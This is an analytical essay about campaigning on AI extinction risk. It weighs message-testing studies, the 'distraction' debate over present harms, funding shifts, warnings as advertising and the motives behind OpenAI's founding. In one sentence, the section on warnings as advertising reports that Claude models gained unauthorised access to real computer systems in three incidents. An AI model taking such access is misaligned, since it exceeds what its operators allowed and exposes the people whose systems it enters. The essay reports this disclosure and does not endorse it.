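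People who attend an evening lecture about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although that survey did not ask respondents to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, had no comparison group. They acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure to agree with the speaker.

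*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks", changes what readers believe about it. The researchers recruited Americans online and randomly assigned them to read different packets of articles. Four packets explained chatbots or recommendation systems in a neutral tone, with or without humanlike language. A fifth, called "Doomsday", warned of catastrophic risks and included a passage comparing AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including about whether humans might lose control of AI.

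The humanlike language made little or no difference, but the 97 people who read the Doomsday packet, out of 815 in the final sample, changed their views substantially and began to describe AI in more human terms. This is the best designed of the three studies for a campaigner's purposes, although Hou and colleagues included the packet only to check that their method could detect a change. The other readers answered similar surveys without reading warnings, so being asked twice does not by itself explain the shift.

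But Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 to read carefully and excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a comprehension test. A cinema advertisement or a post on a phone gets much less attention. So the experiment is good evidence that warnings can persuade people who read them, but weaker evidence about how many people a campaign would persuade.

All three studies measured beliefs within a single session, and none recorded whether anyone wrote to a politician, gave money or voted differently. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to last, but it did not check this for its own articles and videos.

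### Extinction or everyday harms?

Some campaigners have concluded from these findings that they should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a movement. They say this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that could happen to them personally. A parent can more easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot than a takeover by machines, which nobody has lived through.

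Researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which worked best. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling, so each message came up about three times per person. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. The researchers used this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly.

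Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is useful evidence about which messages people prefer, but it can't show how well any of them works. One message would have come first and another last even if all 18, or none, would have prompted people to contact their representatives. Each theme also had only three messages, so a badly written one could lower the whole theme's result. This happened to mental health, where a single line about an AI therapist accounted for much of the poor result.

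Messages about jobs, the favourite theme, may not lead people to act. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for a strategy meant to mobilise voters. Messages about children may be the better choice, because their scores varied least and people in both parties care about the subject.

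Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at what people searched for online. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statements. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. People search without a researcher prompting them, so I would give search data more weight than stated preferences.

 

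The test is also more than a year old. It predates the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so a warning about extinction probably sounded more like science fiction then. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest how much a real event can matter. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that speakers start with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe the Hugging Face attack, then raise catastrophic risks, and finish with specific laws.

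In the July groups, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with quoted warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the quotations with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

The researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not account for all of the improvement. Engagious expected from the start that present problems should come first, and both rounds used that order, so the results don't show whether it works better than opening with extinction. The script in favour of rapid AI development did badly, but the same team wrote both scripts.

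People with a stake in the answer ran several of these studies. The Existential Risk Observatory and Soares want the public to hear about extinction, and their results suggest that this works. Seismic promotes everyday messages, and its test favoured those. The findings are compatible, because a talk about extinction can persuade people who choose to attend it, while the subject is a poor way to get a stranger's attention.

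### Objections to campaigning on jobs and children

The most practical objection to a campaign about jobs is that it wins only job-related policies. According to The Argument, voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. Neither policy would stop a company from training a dangerous model. They might also weaken the pressure for a slowdown, since people with a guaranteed income have less reason to object to automation.

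Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyday concerns can raise the salience of AI as a whole and create "policy demand" for broader measures. They didn't test which policies people would demand, so their results don't directly support this. Engagious provides some support, since participants in its first round backed all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But the participants were reacting to a list someone gave them. A legislator facing voters angry about layoffs will get other lists from unions and employers, so the argument is strongest if safety advocates are also there when the bill is drafted.

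Some policies, such as slowing development, would serve both groups by giving workers time to adjust and researchers time to study the models. But the alliance could break up if a slowdown began to eliminate jobs. Lange notes that heavy investment in data centres is boosting the American economy, so people who joined a campaign to protect their jobs might leave it when construction stopped.

A donor who pays for one more advertisement about AI's threat to jobs may add very little. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters already saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said so of foreign competition or illegal immigration, and politicians and unions have their own reasons to talk about it. But few organisations will explain the risk of extinction unless somebody funds them to.

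Other people object that leading with a lesser worry is dishonest, because a campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone but talks only about chatbots and homework is hiding the reason for the campaign. The usual reply is that speakers always choose which true things to say first, and that many people who fear extinction also care about children and jobs. This reply is convincing for the order Engagious recommends, in which the audience hears about catastrophic risks before the speaker asks for anything, but much less so for a campaign that never mentions those risks. Such a campaign also fails to tell people about a danger that, some argue, they have a right to know about.

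A sharper version of this criticism applies to Trippenbach and colleagues. They explain that vivid stories, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, lead people to think such events are more common than they may be. Yet they recommend using such stories to raise AI's salience, regardless of how common the harm is. Even if every story is true, the audience could come away with a false belief about how often the harm happens. Campaigners could avoid much of this by saying how often it is known to happen, though the story might then be less effective. Since the strategy is published, opponents can also quote it to anyone who feels misled.

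Whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms is a separate question, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested in experiments.

Campaigners could settle much of the argument over which message to use by running a larger experiment. They could randomly assign people to hear about extinction, about jobs, or about jobs and then extinction. A month later, they would ask which laws people wanted and give them an easy way to write to their representative. If 2% of one group wrote and 4% of another, they would need about 1,140 people in each group, or roughly 3,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each participant, that would cost about $56,000, plus more to replace people who dropped out.

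## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Even a persuasive campaign about extinction could do damage if it drew attention or resources away from the harm AI already does. Researchers call this claim the *distraction hypothesis*. Critics have often treated it as obvious, and people worried about extinction have often denied it, both with little evidence.

### The charge in the critics' words

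In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared warnings of an AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, had already objected to that spring's pause letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse. They accused the letter's supporters of ignoring exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also said the letter addressed none of these harms, which was too strong, because it had warned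 about machines spreading propaganda. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* quoted that warning but criticised the letter on other grounds.

Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the charge about regulation more directly. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they listed harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and complained that research from corporate labs serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls with no ability to reason. That comparison looks much weaker now that Claude can prove security properties of software. But the distraction charge doesn't depend on it, since even a real danger can draw attention away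 from other problems.

Critics have repeated the charge as warnings have become more prominent. A few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Lennard wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused the heads of AI companies of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws.

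These critics are making at least three claims, which need different evidence:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Journalists and legislators neglect present harms because extinction takes up their time.
- Donors and experts move their money and careers away from present harms.

### Do people worry less about present harms?

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that talk of extinction has a psychological effect, making hallucinations, lost creative work and invasions of privacy seem trivial compared with annihilation. It illustrates this reaction with the question "why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

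*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on this question with 10,800 people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

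Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from the control group's.

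| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
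| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four would look significant by chance even if every effect were zero, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

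The existential headlines raised the perceived danger of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and if anything it rose slightly, perhaps because learning one frightening thing about a technology makes other frightening claims about it easier to believe. Participants in every group in Study 3 also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

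The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. It deserves more attention than most summaries of the paper give it, because it appeared on the measure that the *BMJ* argument is about. Someone who has just read about extinction might still expect biased decisions to happen but think they matter less.

Study 3 did not replicate Study 2's result. The range of effects compatible with its data, calculated from its p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. Study 3 was also larger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But half of Study 2's participants were British and none of Study 3's were, so a real effect in Britain remains possible, which an inexpensive repeat with British participants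 could test.

Participants in the experiments also read only a few headlines once, which is a poor imitation of months of news coverage. The control group read nothing, so some of the differences could come from reading any alarming news about AI. The ratings in the table let people score every danger highly without having to prioritize, so a person could keep rating bias at 8 out of 10 while no longer thinking about it.

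Polling from September 2026 is consistent with the results. Two weeks after Coxon's warning had spread around the world, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers from AI. Without the same question from August, we can't tell whether concern held steady, but such a high share would be surprising if talk of extinction had stopped people worrying about jobs.

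This evidence doesn't show how institutions behave. A newspaper editor has one front page, and a committee chair may have time for one AI hearing before an election. Either might choose extinction as the topic even if every reader and voter cared more about deepfakes. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but think the questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention are still open.

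### Do journalists and legislators neglect them?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the critics' argument about institutions as a list of effects that talk of extinction supposedly has, plus a premise that these effects distract from present harms, and they objected to every part. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter that many of the critics were attacking, so the strength of the paper's replies deserves careful checking.

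| Claimed effect | Main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives have long done this in other industries, usually by playing risks down |
| Companies steer public discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them |
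| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The reply about investment is convincing but limited. Nobody has shown that the warnings caused the boom, and money for AI could also pay for work on its present faults.

The reply about executives is weaker. AI executives might still gain extra influence by predicting the apocalypse, even though tobacco and energy companies show that an industry can dominate a debate without doing so. Swoboda and colleagues argue that the warnings hurt the companies by making regulation more likely. Later events support both sides. The White House accord of September 2026 relied on companies to regulate themselves, much as Gebru feared. Two months later, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules.

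Their evidence about how companies steer discussion is thin. In February 2024 Google took part of its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". A company's apology after a public scandal is weak evidence of what it discusses with legislators in private.

Their evidence about laws is better. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed a year of prominent extinction warnings, and it still covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

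Swoboda and colleagues also deny that these effects, if real, would amount to distraction. They argue that attention isn't fixed and that a broad worry about AI can lead people to consider many kinds of harm. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, regulators worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, while regulators worried about a takeover might consider that a waste of effort.

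People who claim that attention to present harms held up rely largely on a comparison published in late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and was closer to the extinction camp. He compared Google searches before and after that spring's surge of warnings. Searches for algorithmic bias and for most of the critics' organisations were as frequent afterwards or more so. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He admitted that the model was unrealistic, since many other events could have affected these searches. Searches about copyright also cover far more than AI.

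President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it is no longer evidence that present harms get attention in Washington. But lawmakers have continued to address present harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. That autumn Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots. The chatbot law requires a clear notice if a user could mistake the program for a person, and repeated reminders for children. According to Freire and colleagues, New York makes companion services remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

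California enacted both kinds of law within a fortnight, which suggests that legislators' attention to one doesn't have to reduce their attention to the other. Within two months of Lennard's article, voters' opposition to data centres had helped shape important races in the midterm elections, despite all the talk of extinction.

### A stronger argument about the political agenda

Counting laws can't settle the matter, though, because nobody knows which laws legislators would have passed if they had heard less about extinction. Critics can also point out that the laws above address harms that make vivid stories, such as deepfake pornography and chatbots that befriend children, but do almost nothing for the exploited workers on Gebru's 2023 list or about the concentration of power.

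I think the critics' best argument is about who gets to define the problem. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and colleagues, argues that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Once officials understand "AI safety" to mean catastrophe, they invite experts on catastrophe, who recommend tests for catastrophe, and new institutes then hire people who can run those tests. This can happen without anyone caring less about bias. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

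The definition also affects whom a law covers. Rules for catastrophic risk usually apply to the largest models, because those are the most capable. Such rules don't cover a small program that wrongly rejects job applicants or picks out the wrong face in a police database. Newsom gave a similar reason for the 2024 veto, saying that the bill focused on major models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be equally disruptive. He also worried about burdening California's AI companies, which is another explanation for the veto.

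Freire and colleagues cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the related claim that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. News coverage could widen that gap. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists who blame both the people who predict doom and the reporters who invite them.

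This argument is plausible, and the summit is a real example of what it describes. But the British organisers said that an international meeting should deal with dangers that cross borders, and that existing processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. How good that explanation is depends on whether those processes then dealt with these problems.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the AI Snake Oil newsletter's criticism of the pause letter, no longer thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He says it has distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His reversal is stronger evidence than a similar judgement from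 someone at the Future of Life Institute, because he had no obvious motive to help the other side, but it is still one expert's impression.

A researcher could test the agenda argument properly by using the witness lists and transcripts that legislatures publish to measure how much time committees spent on each kind of harm, and whom they invited, before and after the warnings of September 2026. If hearings about bias or surveillance became rarer while the total number of AI hearings stayed the same, the critics would have the evidence they currently lack.

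### Do money and experts move away?

Critics had little reason for alarm about funding in 2023. The three main AI safety funds gave about $80 million that year. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, although they set no timetable.

Funding for individual organisations also rose. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Foundations often take many months to approve a grant, so these decisions may have come too early to reflect any change of mood.

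The balance has since reversed. In October 2025 another group of ten foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on AI's effects on areas such as work, education and democracy. That averages $100 million a year, while the 13 safety funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026 alone. These totals aren't strictly comparable, since other donors also fund work on present harms and some safety grants help with both. The gap is still probably large enough for young researchers to notice when they look for paid work.

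A gap this large doesn't mean that one cause took money from the other. The biggest safety donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose other large cause is global health. If they had never heard of AI risk, the money would more likely have gone to bed nets than to audits of hiring software. So the clearest trade-off may be with causes unrelated to AI. New donors from Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to predict, because some of them know the technology's present faults well and might otherwise have paid to fix them.

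The claim about experts has the least evidence either way. Safety papers have grown from 0.3% to 8.3% of the main machine learning conferences since 2019, but this doesn't show that researchers left fairness to write them, since they could have come from anywhere in a rapidly growing field. For the critics, the more likely danger is that established researchers stay in their fields while students choose safety because fellowships are available. Comparing what doctoral students proposed to study when they applied with what they ended up publishing could help test this, but I know of no study that has done so.

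### When a shift of attention is justified

Critics who call talk of extinction a "distraction" also assume part of what they need to prove. If a doctor treating a sprained wrist notices signs of a heart attack, nobody complains that the heart distracted from the wrist. Even if the critics proved that attention had shifted away from present harms, the shift would be a mistake only if extinction deserved less attention than it gained.

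Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, used this point against *Nature*. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The critics therefore carry a heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would do far more harm than needlessly investigating one. Price thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the confidence required.

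Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for acceptable risk. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, since one figure covers a single flight and the other the whole future of a technology, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap. Although the 5% estimate is unreliable, it would have to be too high by an enormous factor before the principle allowed anyone to ignore the danger.

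But the principle implies only that people shouldn't ignore extinction. How much time and money legislators should give the subject depends on what the next hour or dollar would achieve. Wrongful arrests are already happening, and legislators know some ways to prevent them. If another hearing on extinction would produce only more warnings, a hearing on facial recognition might do more good, even if one accepts Price's argument completely.

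The 2023 comparison concludes that the dispute is itself something of a distraction. Until people agree on the size of the risks, they can't agree on which subject is distracting from the other, and if they did agree, they would have little left to argue about. This oversimplifies a little, because donors and legislators have to divide their time before the experts agree. But it does explain why new data on headlines and grants have changed so few minds.

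### Do present harms crowd out extinction?

Some people worried about extinction argue the reverse, that present harms distract from the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller modern problems derailed work on the danger that AI might kill everyone. Others argued in 2025 that the word "safety" was now so closely associated with bias and similar concerns that the Trump administration would not listen to anything called that.

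Some political evidence supports this. California's 2024 decisions favoured action on present harms, and voters in 2026 were angrier about data centres than about superintelligence. The surge in searches about existential risk in spring 2023 soon faded, while interest in several of the critics kept growing. But action on present harms may simply be more popular. Newsom's veto doesn't show that the deepfake bills took support away from the vetoed bill. President Trump dismissed the fear of extinction itself as a hoax, which suggests that a different word for "safety" would not have been enough.

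One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read only about immediate harms, so the experiments could also test the reverse claim, that talk of present harms distracts individuals from extinction risk. But their article concentrates on the effects of the existential headlines, and a finding in one direction may not hold in the other. The claim about money looks plainly false at present, given how fast safety funding has grown.

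A more careful version of the complaint concerns remedies. Stopping the development of more powerful models would also give society time to deal with bias and lost jobs, whereas a company could remove the bias from its models, satisfy its critics and still build a superintelligence. But a pause would do nothing about the faulty systems that police forces and employers already use, so people worried about extinction have a reason to offer the critics something more.

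### Shared causes and remedies

Other writers don't think we have to choose between the two worries. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. They use *risk factor* to mean something that may not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes it more likely that something else will, or weakens our ability to respond. Their standard example is a war between great powers, which could push the countries involved to use or develop weapons of mass destruction.

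They trace several paths of this kind from AI that already existed in 2022. Competition between states over AI could make cooperation harder and discourage caution. Technology companies can also become powerful enough to resist government regulation. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Governments would probably face similar resistance if they tried to make a company stop training a model.

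The paper presents these connections as a hypothesis and does not estimate their strength. Almost any social problem could count as a risk factor if the chain of causes is long enough. Before funding work against disinformation, a donor concerned only with extinction would need to know that it lowers the risk by more than spending the same money on, say, inspecting AI labs. The critics may not welcome the argument either, because a person wrongly arrested after a faulty face match has been harmed whether or not the error makes nuclear war more likely.

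The case for shared remedies is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind about which harm matters more. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser quoted by VentureBeat, cited a working group of experts from several fields that wanted urgent attention to both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon". Even Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media.

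Liability may be the best example of a policy that addresses both present harms and the risk of extinction. Gebru wants companies to answer for their products under existing law, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest donors to work on extinction, lists liability laws among the priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A company that had to pay for the damage its systems caused would have a reason to guard against both biased decisions and runaway agents. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so liability would reduce that risk only by making companies more careful in general. Independent audits could also serve both purposes if auditors tested whether systems discriminate and whether they help users make dangerous pathogens.

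Other remedies conflict. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, so that outsiders can find bias and stolen work. People who fear misuse or a race between companies may want to keep some of that information secret, because it could help others build equally powerful systems. Companies could compromise by giving the details only to regulators and accredited researchers, but the workers and artists Gebru speaks for would then have to trust those people to check for them.

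The political alliance is also becoming easier to imagine. On the day Lennard's article appeared, another left-wing magazine published the opposite view, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, treats possible extinction as one more reason not to let private companies shape the human future. Gebru and her colleagues objected to the same concentration of power in 2023, so a campaign against it could include people who will never agree about superintelligence.

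## Other ways that publicity could do harm

Even if talk of extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, it could backfire on those who worry about extinction. A warning about an AI product might help sell it, or persuade someone to build a rival. Warnings might also turn AI safety into one party's cause, make people tired of hearing about it, or encourage someone to commit violence.

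### Warnings as advertising

Warning people that AI could kill everyone also tells them that AI is very powerful, which may persuade investors and customers to pay for it. Their money would then speed up the development that the warning was meant to slow. Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, makes this argument about the alarm of September 2026 in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writing that a warning can be both "alarmist and advertising".

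Jacob Coxon insisted in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio thinks such warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it, so Coxon's sincerity wouldn't refute him. But Serazio's claim depends on how buyers respond, and he offers little evidence about that. His own research suggests otherwise, since he found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs in more than seventy recent AI commercials. If fear of extinction sold software, companies would presumably use it more often in their advertisements.

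In July 2026, Anthropic ran an ad during a World Cup quarterfinal that opened with a burning house. A voice asked who would "hit the brakes if we need to", and the ad cut to a cemetery. Landymore (2026) reports in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* that viewers mocked the ad online and that Sam Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. In STALKR's *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), the picture researchers who worked on the ad describe some of its images as "outright provocative" and explain that the aim was to make viewers ask questions.

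The commercial promotes Anthropic's trustworthiness more than Claude's power. On the campaign's web page, *There's hope in hard questions*, Anthropic describes its purpose as answering the hardest questions about AI, and Claude as a tool that helps people answer their own. A viewer who believes this has a reason to choose Claude over a rival's chatbot, but no new reason to want AI. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* casts doubt on whether the pitch will work, because it clashes with how the public sees the technology.

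The best evidence that a warning is sincere is that the speaker gave something up to make it. Coxon left a job at a company that was preparing to sell shares. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI years before there were chatbots to sell. A company's warnings are harder to judge, but outsiders can check whether its private documents match its public statements, whether it accepts limits that it can't later drop, and whether it admits to specific failures. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), published with the film, promised to report what the company was doing about people's concerns and where it fell short. Three weeks later, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Reporting such incidents is much worse advertising than showing a cemetery, because business customers can easily imagine one happening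 to them.

Researchers could test the effect on buyers by showing a warning to a random half of a group of investors or corporate customers, then asking everyone how much they would spend on AI and which regulations they would support. Until someone does this, the charge that warnings help sell AI is most plausible against companies that speak vaguely about how powerful their own products are. A campaigner who has nothing to sell and describes a particular fault gives buyers little reason to spend more.

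### Whether early warnings helped to create OpenAI

Warnings about AI risk can also lead people to start competing projects. Someone with money or talent may accept that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, distrust whoever is closest to building it, and decide that it would be safer to build it first. The new project then speeds up the race. OpenAI is a good test of this explanation because its founders wrote down their reasons at the time.

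In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following February Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology and thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI.

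On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI launched that December and said in its announcement that it hoped a leading research institution would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

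These documents match the story closely enough that early warnings very probably contributed to OpenAI's founding. Altman went further in 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". That is weaker evidence, because he wrote it seven years afterwards, about a prominent critic of his company. The 2015 email also shows another motive, fear of Google. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, so there would have been a race of some kind without OpenAI. But DeepMind had also benefited from the early movement, because its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through MIRI's Singularity Summit. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they wanted to focus on safety, and started another competitor.

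It is much less clear how much all this accelerated AI. Many of OpenAI's researchers would otherwise have worked at Google or a university, and the field was already advancing quickly. Paul Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks, but that covers only one product. OpenAI's early bet on training ever larger models may have mattered more, and nobody has a good estimate of when another company would have done the same.

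Publicity about AI risk could also push governments to race to build AI. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial claimed that the doomsday narrative fuels such a race, which could lead to conflict fought with AI-powered weapons. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a warning about existential risk need not portray AI as an all-powerful machine that nations must build at any cost. For example, some researchers warn about AI systems that could help someone make a biological weapon, which would not require an all-powerful machine.

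A warning about one country's weapon has helped to start a race before. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped to start the American bomb project. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Its report shows that officials can be drawn into the race, but it doesn't show that safety campaigners were responsible, because the commission was worried about losing to China, not about extinction.

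Bostrom's book had explained that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. This could persuade a cautious reader to slow down but an ambitious one to hurry. The harm depends on who hears the message, and very few cinemagoers could found an AI lab. The history of OpenAI is therefore a better argument against privately alarming billionaires and officials than against mass campaigns. Campaigners who do talk to such people can stress that the winner might not control what it had built, but this may not deter them, since Altman had read that argument and still co-founded OpenAI.

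### Whether AI safety becomes a partisan cause

A strict American law would need Republican votes to survive President Trump's veto. Publicity could make those votes harder to get. If prominent Democrats adopt the cause, Republican voters may take this as a sign to oppose it, and may then punish their representatives for supporting it.

Something like this seems to have happened with climate change. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and found that messages from Democratic politicians were much more common than denials from Republican ones. Republican voters' growing scepticism was more closely linked to what Democrats said than to what Republican leaders said. The voters may have been reacting against the messengers, which is discouraging for a campaign that relies on whichever politicians are most willing to speak.

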